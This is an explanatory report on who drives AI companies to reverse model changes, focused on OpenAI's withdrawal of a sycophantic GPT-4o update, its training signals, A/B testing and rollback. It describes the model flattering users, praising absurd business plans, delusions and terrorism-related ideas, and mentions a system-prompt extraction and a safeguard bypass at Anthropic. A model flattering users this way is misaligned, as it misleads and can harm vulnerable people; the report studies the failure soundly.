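# Who decides when an AI company reverses a model change: user, commercial and government pressure in documented cases

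## How a deployed model is changed back, and how to tell whose pressure decided it

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), keep changing them after release. They retrain the underlying model, rewrite its instructions, tighten or loosen its filters and withdraw older versions, often with little or no announcement. They sometimes reverse these changes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. Replika, a companion app, removed erotic roleplay in 2023 and later restored part of it. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model, which came back two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

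A reversal undoes a change that a company has deployed or announced, for example by restoring access, lifting a restriction or cancelling a plan. A rollback is a reversal that puts an earlier version of a model or its settings back into service. Retirement ends a model's availability in a product, though developers may still be able to use it through the company's API, the interface through which outside programs send it requests.

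### What a company can change, and how fast it can change it back

The trained model itself is the slowest thing to change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates one. Engineers fine-tune a base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI combines many kinds of score, called reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives each one shapes the resulting model. GPT-4o went through five major updates of this sort in its first year in ChatGPT.

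A badly weighted mix of training signals can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Signals based on thumbs-up ratings can contribute to this, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Retraining a model to remove such a fault takes time, but a company that has kept the previous version can restore it quickly. OpenAI began returning ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o on a Monday and needed about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. Only staff who control the company's deployment systems can restore a previous version.

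The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, is much quicker to change because editing it requires no retraining. Users seldom see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, says that even developers who build on those models may not know such messages exist or what they contain. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI edited the prompt late on the Sunday night to limit the worst of the behaviour, hours before it started the full rollback.

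A single employee may be able to change a deployed model. In February 2025, someone at xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Users on X found the line because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then removed it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. xAI called this edit unauthorized in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, and it began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also promised checks to stop employees changing prompts without review, according to the TV station WSVN.

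Product settings, like prompts, can be changed back quickly, but the decision to do so can take much longer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for two changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, in the spring of 2026. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's replies, and on 20 April it removed the line. On 4 March it had lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried notices and a clearer selector, found that most users stayed on medium anyway, and restored the higher setting on 7 April. Restoring it only required sending a different value to the model, so the 34 days between the two changes were spent reaching the decision.

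Filters are separate from the model, and many rely on a classifier, a program that flags certain requests or answers so that the company can block or redirect them. The company's safety staff can change the threshold at which a classifier flags something, or switch it off for one group of customers, without changing the model. Loosening a classifier can therefore be quick, but training it to make finer distinctions takes longer. Safeguards of this general kind attract complaints from opposite sides. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad, and that the government apparently believed someone had found a way around them.

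In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router, software that selects which model answers each message. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, when it was several, some weaker and cheaper and others stronger and more expensive. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 system card, a document accompanying the release, that it trains the router continuously on signals from real use, including when users switch models. Users can therefore change the router's behaviour without complaining. The router can also override their choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, by the independent researcher Wu (2026), records that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a model other than the one the user had picked.

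OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers on the $5 plan, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default. It kept the router for others. The Decoder, a technology news site citing the magazine WIRED, described the removal as quiet.

That leaves the menu, the list of models that each class of customer can choose from. It includes a default model, which answers when the user has not chosen one. When OpenAI reorganised its menu in 2026, it made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for its Free and Go plans and gave an updated GPT-5.6 Sol to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. The default matters because many people never change it, as Anthropic found with its effort setting. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was the default for 451 of its 641 days in ChatGPT. Product managers can return a model to the menu quickly if the company still has the model and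 the computing capacity to run it. They can also return it to only some customers, which makes the menu the easiest place to grant a partial concession.

### Who can press

All these changes happen on the company's own servers, where subscribers cannot keep an old version running and regulators cannot edit the prompt. (If a company has published a model's trained weights, anyone with a copy can go on using it.) The company carries out every change, even one it thinks is a mistake, so the useful question is who got the company to make it.

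Wu borrows a distinction from the economist Albert Hirschman, who described two responses to a service that gets worse, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Free users have plenty of voice, but the company loses no subscription when they leave. Their exit still shows up in the return rate, which is the share of users who come back within a day or a week, and in A/B tests, which compare the behavior of users given a new version with that of users who keep the old one. Subscribers can cancel, business customers can move whole contracts, and developers can rebuild their software on a competitor's model. Exit is harder than it sounds for people who have spent a year fitting their habits to one model, since a functionally similar one may not suit them.

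Staff can object before a launch, resign, talk to reporters or, as at xAI, make the change themselves. Investors supply money and expect growth in return. Rivals put pressure on the company by offering what it withholds. The press can quickly turn a scattered complaint into a scandal. Courts can award damages and issue orders, regulators can fine a company or bar its product from a market, and governments can give it direct orders. OpenAI takes such pressures into account in its Model Spec, where one of the three main aims is to keep the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm.

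### Four tests for decisive pressure

Several of these parties usually press the company at once. Pressure from one of them is decisive if the evidence indicates that, without it, the company would have reversed the change at a different time, in a different way, or not at all. Four tests help identify the decisive pressure.

Timing is the most obvious evidence of whose pressure decided a reversal. Anthropic received the government's order on Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and announced the model's removal the same day, while saying that it disagreed. Because Anthropic acted so abruptly and against its own stated judgement, there is little room for an explanation other than the order. Most cases are less clear, because a reversal that follows a week of protest may also follow a week of bad usage figures that nobody outside the company has seen.

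Who received the concession can also suggest whose pressure mattered. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users objected to its removal, it restored the model to the menu only for paying users, The Decoder reported, although free users had lost it too. This suggests that subscription revenue influenced the decision, but a company might also limit an older model to paying users only because it costs money to run.

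Comparing cases can show whether the same pressure failed elsewhere. Supporters of GPT-4o got it back in August 2025 but lost it in February 2026, when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice. They had kept posting in between, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Protest alone therefore cannot explain the first outcome, and something that changed between the two dates must be part of the explanation. No two episodes are identical, though, and a count of posts is a rough measure of how many customers cared.

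The fourth test compares internal testimony with the company's public reason. Emails, court exhibits, leaks and former employees' accounts can reveal a motive that the announcement left out, but they need careful handling. In November 2025, three months before the retirement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" on X and hoped it would die soon. Wu treats the remark as part of the controversy. It shows hostility to the model inside the company, but it is not evidence that roon had any say in the decision.

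All four tests depend on a record written mostly by the companies themselves. xAI did not identify the employee behind the May edit, and the public first learned about the government's evidence on Fable 5 largely from Anthropic, which had an incentive to present it as weak. Some companies are more candid than others. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off and that the company launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it. Even so, a company choosing what to publish will find it more comfortable to credit a reversal to its users than to its lawyers or investors.

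The other difficulty is that a reversal can have more than one cause. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from it. When customers complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line. It would not have looked again without the complaints or clearly identified the line as a cause without the evaluation, so an accurate account of the reversal includes both.

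### Direction

Knowing whose pressure decided a reversal does not establish its direction. Direction means whether the reversal made the model more cautious or restricted, or gave users more of what they asked for. Withdrawing a flattering update is a move towards caution. Restoring a model that users missed is a move towards their requests, as is restoring Claude Code's higher effort setting, which raised no evident safety question.

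OpenAI publishes a standard, the Model Spec, against which a reversal of its models can be judged. The Spec is a target, and OpenAI does not claim that its models already meet it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of current model behaviour, that any employee can propose changes, and that a broad group from several departments approves the final text. The Spec includes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user, which is useful for judging changes made under commercial pressure. But it covers the model and not the whole product, so it is much less useful for judging a change to which models appear in the menu.

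The newest version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organizes its guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

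A change that makes a model more cautious is not necessarily better for users. Neither is a change that users asked for, since people who tried the flattering GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test liked it. One of the examples OpenAI published with the first Model Spec in 2024 shows how caution can be worse for users. The owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Refusing is the more cautious reply because a thief could use the same list, but OpenAI marked it as the worse answer, since it gives an honest shopkeeper no help.

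## How user ratings and return visits carried a flattering GPT-4o update to launch

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model praised people and agreed with them so freely that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update.

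Users' reactions shaped the update, though there is no sign that any user had asked for a more flattering chatbot. OpenAI used their ratings to score the model's answers in training, then treated their preferences and return visits in a trial as the case for releasing the update.

### Training on what users liked

A GPT-4o update has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, so the result depends on those examples. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only scores for its responses, and over many prompts it drifts towards whatever scores well, including habits that nobody meant to reward.

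OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before April 2025. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards user feedback, and away from professional evaluations, had helped make the model sycophantic. According to the article, which Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI turned those choices into a training signal that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

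Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this signal hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick a favourite. Engineers therefore kept using such signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

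The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users don't rate the answers a model produces during training, so companies that train on clicks usually build a separate program that predicts from past ratings how users would rate a new answer, and they use the prediction as the score. OpenAI has not published how it turned clicks into scores. Under any method, though, a click doesn't show why the user liked or disliked an answer. If one person clicks thumbs up because an answer was correct and another because it was kind about their business plan, training rewards both.

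OpenAI still finds user ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it judged that the April changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user shows ChatGPT a mediocre short story, and the model can reply with an honest critique or a flattering one. The honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from the click signal, while the flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the click signal has a share *w* of the total weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer's combined score is 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*, and the flattering answer's is 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The flattering answer therefore scores higher when *w* is above 0.375.

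| Click signal's weight (*w*) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Honest |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Honest |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattering |

The main signal scores the honest answer 0.3 higher in every row, but that margin counts for less as weight shifts to the click signal. The flattering answer comes out ahead well before the click signal has half the weight, because the click signal scores it 0.5 higher.

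Two changes can each look harmless alone and still fail together. In the same example, if two teams each add a reward for answers users like, and each reward raises *w* by 0.2, the honest answer still leads by 0.72 to 0.58 with either reward alone. With both, *w* is 0.4 and the flattering answer scores slightly higher.

OpenAI said its engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one model. The April update combined a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It has not published the weights it gave its reward signals,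 so outsiders cannot check how much the balance among them changed.

Researchers had documented the risk years earlier. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study, using 266 common misconceptions, in which the programs that score answers during training often rated a well-written flattering reply above a more accurate one. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, later told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated their feedback.

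The system prompt may have added to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the system message used at launch had unintended effects. The prompt was probably not the whole cause, because OpenAI edited it on the Sunday night and still went back to an older model.

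### What the checks could catch

OpenAI's offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of questions, without live users, to measure skills such as mathematics and coding, chat performance and personality. The April candidate generally did well, including on the evaluations that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

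This gap is hard to excuse. The Model Spec already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law pointed out. Sycophancy was also measurable. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

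Safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them tested whether a malicious user could get the model to cause direct harm. They also covered answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Flattery, by contrast, mostly harms people who ask in good faith about a bad plan and come away more confident in it. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Georgetown Law adds that the Financial Times had reported on 10 April that OpenAI was substantially cutting the time and resources it gave to safety testing. That report may describe conditions at OpenAI that month, but more time would not have helped much here, since the evaluations did not include a test for flattery.

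Experienced model designers at the company also talked to each candidate in what they called "vibe checks", judging whether it seemed helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. The checks were meant to catch faults that the automated tests and user trials had missed.

Once OpenAI thought a candidate model was a likely improvement, it ran a small A/B test that looked at users' thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Such a test is good at detecting what people do, but in April it had a weakness. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and was now counting thumbs-up clicks as evidence of quality. If the training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, the test would have shown a high approval rate.

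A small trial is also bad at detecting harm to a few people. When OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations later in 2025, it found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A hypothetical trial group of 10,000 would include about seven such users, and they might not count against the new version at all. Some of the people whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as suffering devastating consequences that spring and summer used ChatGPT for many hours every day, and a return rate counts each of them as a success.

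### The candidate called HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o in slightly different ways, hoping to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They tested the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety with users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

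In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, a product manager who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial. Colleagues who were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the company.

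According to the article that Low reprinted, staff could see on internal dashboards how much GPT-4o contributed to the number of daily users, and the company promoted that contribution to them in town-hall meetings and on Slack. One person who had worked on the model described the gain in engagement from user signals as a "wow" bump.

OpenAI defends its use of return visits as a measure by saying that people return to a product that is useful to them. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that it aimed for "healthy engagement". But only a month before the launch, the company's own research had given it a reason for doubt. Safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

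That finding makes a rising return rate an ambiguous sign, though it does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the researchers suggested having ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months.

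HH's critics were on Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had spent years making it warmer. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off and was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. When the company had to decide whether to launch HH, it went with the performance metrics.

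OpenAI's published account is milder. It says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, although the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The difference matters because overruling people who had named a fault that the Model Spec warned against is a worse mistake than overruling a vague unease. Both accounts could be true if the team raised sycophancy on Slack and the formal test reports mentioned only tone. The employees' account is more specific, though, and OpenAI wrote its own to explain an embarrassing mistake.

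Both accounts say the trial users' approval was the deciding factor in the launch, but neither identifies who made the decision. Georgetown Law listed that among its open questions in July 2025.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the update on X on 25 April as an improvement in "both intelligence and personality". The company had expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it gave users little detail in the release notes.

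### Whether people prefer a flattering model

OpenAI has not published the results of its A/B test. HH also differed from the earlier model in more than its flattery, so its success in the test does not prove that people liked being flattered. Experiments that vary only the flattery give better evidence of that.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that the researchers had modified either to take their side or not to. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about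 as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies roughly 9 to 15% higher. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering model 6 to 9% more and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher. After a live chat with the flattering model, people also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those in the flattered groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

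These experiments compared only models that approved of people with models that disapproved of them, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled models in random order, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them, and then choose which to go on talking to. The affirming model was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third or so expected if style made no difference. People who picked it were more likely to report that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

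Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which those assigned to a model talked to it every other day. Users of the affirming model felt increasingly understood by it. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, but a company that tracked only ratings and return visits would miss it while seeing approval rise.

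The best evidence against a general appetite for flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included how much to invest and how much money to share with a stranger. For most of these decisions, participants first talked to one of two versions of a chatbot, without knowing which. One version imitated the style of consumer products such as ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were already leaning.

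In ratings collected after about 10,000 chats, participants found the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. For a randomly selected 1% of participants, their answer about wanting the same chatbot again determined which one they got later, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly.

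Even the ordinary version was sycophantic in this experiment, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was leaning towards. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already supply about as much validation as people want. HH's win counts somewhat against that view, unless users were responding to its other improvements. How much validation people want probably also depends on the conversation. Someone working out a tax bill needs the right answer, while someone describing a row with a sister may mainly want sympathy. An average across all of ChatGPT's users combines both kinds of conversation.

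Ratings from real conversations are consistent with the experiments on personal conflicts. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, most often through flattering validation that the user had sought and then built upon. Users tended to give higher thumbs ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a company that trained on those ratings would reward its model for such conversations.

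People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones, with a standardised difference of 2.32, where 0.8 counts as large. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who were evaluating advice often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". OpenAI's A/B test was more like the Cheng experiments, because it recorded whether people liked the answers and came back, not whether they thought the model was flattering them.

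### Pressure from people who had asked for nothing

Hirschman described two ways customers can choose to respond when a company's service gets worse, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). The people in OpenAI's trial did neither. Users who clicked thumbs up were reacting to one answer and had no reason to think they were voting on the personality that 500 million people would get. A return visit was even less like a request. In effect, the A/B test estimated before launch whether users would leave.

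The trial users' behaviour still determined which model shipped. If they had been indifferent to HH, the company would presumably have released another of the finalists or kept working.

People at OpenAI, not users, decided how much users' behaviour would count. They chose to train on clicks, adopted the return rate as a yardstick and ranked an A/B result above the judgement of Model Behavior, the team responsible for tone. Their reasons were partly financial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, where success partly meant continually increasing the number of people who used ChatGPT and paid for it. If Model Behavior had held a veto, the update would not have launched, even with the same clicks and return visits. On this evidence, the pressure came mainly from OpenAI's own need for growth, and the company used users' behaviour to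 justify the launch.

OpenAI had some reason to trust its users' clicks over its specialists' judgment. Clicks are at least first-hand evidence, while specialists can be wrong about what other people want, and a company that overrules its customers' evident preferences on the word of a few designers can fairly be called paternalistic. But the clicks were evidence about single answers, and OpenAI used them to choose a manner for every conversation. OpenAI conceded much of this in its first statement, when it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A person can enjoy each compliment and still object to a chatbot that compliments everybody. Nobody in the trial was well placed to make that objection, because each person saw only their own conversations.

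## Why OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within four days

OpenAI began releasing HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025, and everyone had it by the end of the next day. OpenAI presented it as a small change in its *Model Release Notes*, which listed better-timed saving of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. OpenAI had withdrawn it by 29 April.

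### What each step could fix

OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage, user feedback and its own internal signals. It had no measure of sycophancy, and usage figures had favoured HH in the A/B test, so user feedback was the remaining way to spot the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's most vocal users hated the update from the start.

On Sunday 27 April, Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although he said parts of them were very good. He promised some fixes that day and others later in the week. OpenAI decided the same day to drop the update, called HH.

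Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer, published the old and new wording on his blog. The new prompt dropped the instruction to match the user's "vibe" and told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI called the new wording an antidote, which suggested that the old wording had caused the problem. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

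The edit took effect quickly, but it could only restrain the sycophancy that training had put into the model. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder cited that week, argued that once a company has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and no setting can switch it off. Joanne Jang of OpenAI similarly told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

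The full rollback began on Monday and replaced HH itself with an older version. Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and said paying users would "hopefully" follow later that day, Fortune reported. The rollback also removed any improvements HH had made, and it could not fix any faults already present in the older version.

OpenAI decided to withdraw the update before it knew what had gone wrong. The ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters on Monday, the day after the decision, to find the cause. Engineers often handle a failed website this way, restoring the last working version and investigating afterwards. Willison thought OpenAI's later account read like a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

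### How screenshots beat an average

Irritation with GPT-4o had been growing before the launch. eWeek reported that discussion of its eagerness to please reached a critical mass that week, with users objecting that the praise wasted tokens, the chunks of text a model produces, and got in the way of answers. Once the update was out, users posted screenshots, including one described by VentureBeat in which ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. ChatGPT told another user, who had asked mockingly about a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. In darker examples, it praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions, and another user posted what they called an open endorsement of ideas related to terrorism.

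Prominent people in the industry also raised concerns. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, warned that models tuned to please become "suck-ups" that cannot disagree even when disagreeing would help the user. Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, reposted warnings about psychological manipulation.

These complaints contained information that the A/B test could not collect. Several came from people who tested the model by giving it a terrible idea, knowing what an honest reply would be, and published its response. Participants in the A/B test presumably asked real questions whose answers they did not know.

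The people judging the answers were also different. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. People who use ChatGPT's thumbs buttons rate answers to their own prompts, as did users in the trial. Someone reading a stranger's screenshot on X has not been complimented and can see how absurd the compliment is. Readers could also see the same gushing tone in dozens of other people's conversations.

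A test can accurately show that users prefer an update on average, even if a minority dislikes it enough to cause a public backlash. In an invented example, nine users in ten score the update 0.1 above the old version, and the tenth scores it 0.5 below. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the update passes its test. If the product has 500 million weekly users, though, 50 million of them dislike the update. If only one in a thousand of those people posts a screenshot, that makes 50,000 posts.

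One genuine screenshot of ChatGPT applauding a ridiculous business plan shows the model breaking the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, however many people clicked thumbs up. Lambert applies a rule of thumb from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, generally because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

The rule can mislead because people post the worst examples and ignore the ordinary ones. Jang acknowledged that some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, particularly for brainstorming and design. Lambert wondered whether HH might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. Because OpenAI still had the previous version, it could withdraw HH first and decide later what was worth keeping.

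### The version that came back

In its first public explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said the restored model, which staff called GG, had "more balanced behavior". OpenAI had released that model on 27 March, saying it felt more intuitive and creative, followed detailed instructions better and wrote cleaner code. Willison noted at the time that it went straight to second place on LM Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5.

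Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates covered both HH, the withdrawn version, and GG, the one before it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The update before GG dated from 29 January, according to the release notes, so removing GG too would have meant going back to that version.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead identifies the restored version as the one from 20 November 2024. The evidence for GG is better, because OpenAI wrote that it had reverted only the most recent update and restored "the previous GPT-4o version", which fits GG and not a model three updates older.

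OpenAI also adjusted the prompt of the model that stayed in service, so users did not get GG exactly as it had been in March. The GPT-5 system card, published in August, gave a clearer picture of how flattering GPT-4o remained. On a fixed set of messages chosen to elicit flattery, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were less common with the new model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

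OpenAI was promoting GPT-5 when it published these figures, and it designed the tests itself. The baseline is also uncertain, though it was probably GG, because the release notes list only one change to GPT-4o between the rollback and August, an edit to its instructions about generating images. Even with those reservations, the rollback looks partial. It returned ChatGPT to the previous, more cautious version, and so left a model that the chief executive had publicly called too sycophantic as the default for another 100 days. OpenAI's published scores do not include HH, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

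### Who made OpenAI act

The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding mainly to users. Complaints began as soon as people had the update, and OpenAI decided to withdraw it within two days. Its explanations partly support this. On 29 April it thanked "everyone who's spoken up", and on 2 May it listed user feedback among the signals it had been monitoring.

The Model Behavior team had raised the same objection before the launch and been overruled. After the launch, OpenAI accepted it within a weekend. The main difference was that thousands of people outside the company could now see the fault. The team's earlier warning may have helped, since managers who had already heard it had less reason to dismiss the screenshots as a few odd cases.

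Private messages had a much weaker effect than public ones. In March, Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it, and GPT-4o stayed as it was. The comparison is imperfect because these people were delighted with the chatbot, but their emails were arguably stronger evidence of harm than a public joke about cereal.

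OpenAI can reverse a change without any outcry when its own monitoring detects the fault. In early June 2025 it deployed a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In April it had no such monitor for sycophancy, so users detected the problem in the GPT-4o update. Without them, OpenAI would probably have found it later.

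The press influenced OpenAI's explanation more than its decision to withdraw the update, since most of the coverage came after Altman had acknowledged the problem on Sunday. On 30 April Willison wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. He called OpenAI's first statement relatively thin, and found its content less notable than the fact that the company had addressed the bug on its news site at all. Two days later OpenAI published a much fuller statement, in which it admitted that it had overruled its testers.

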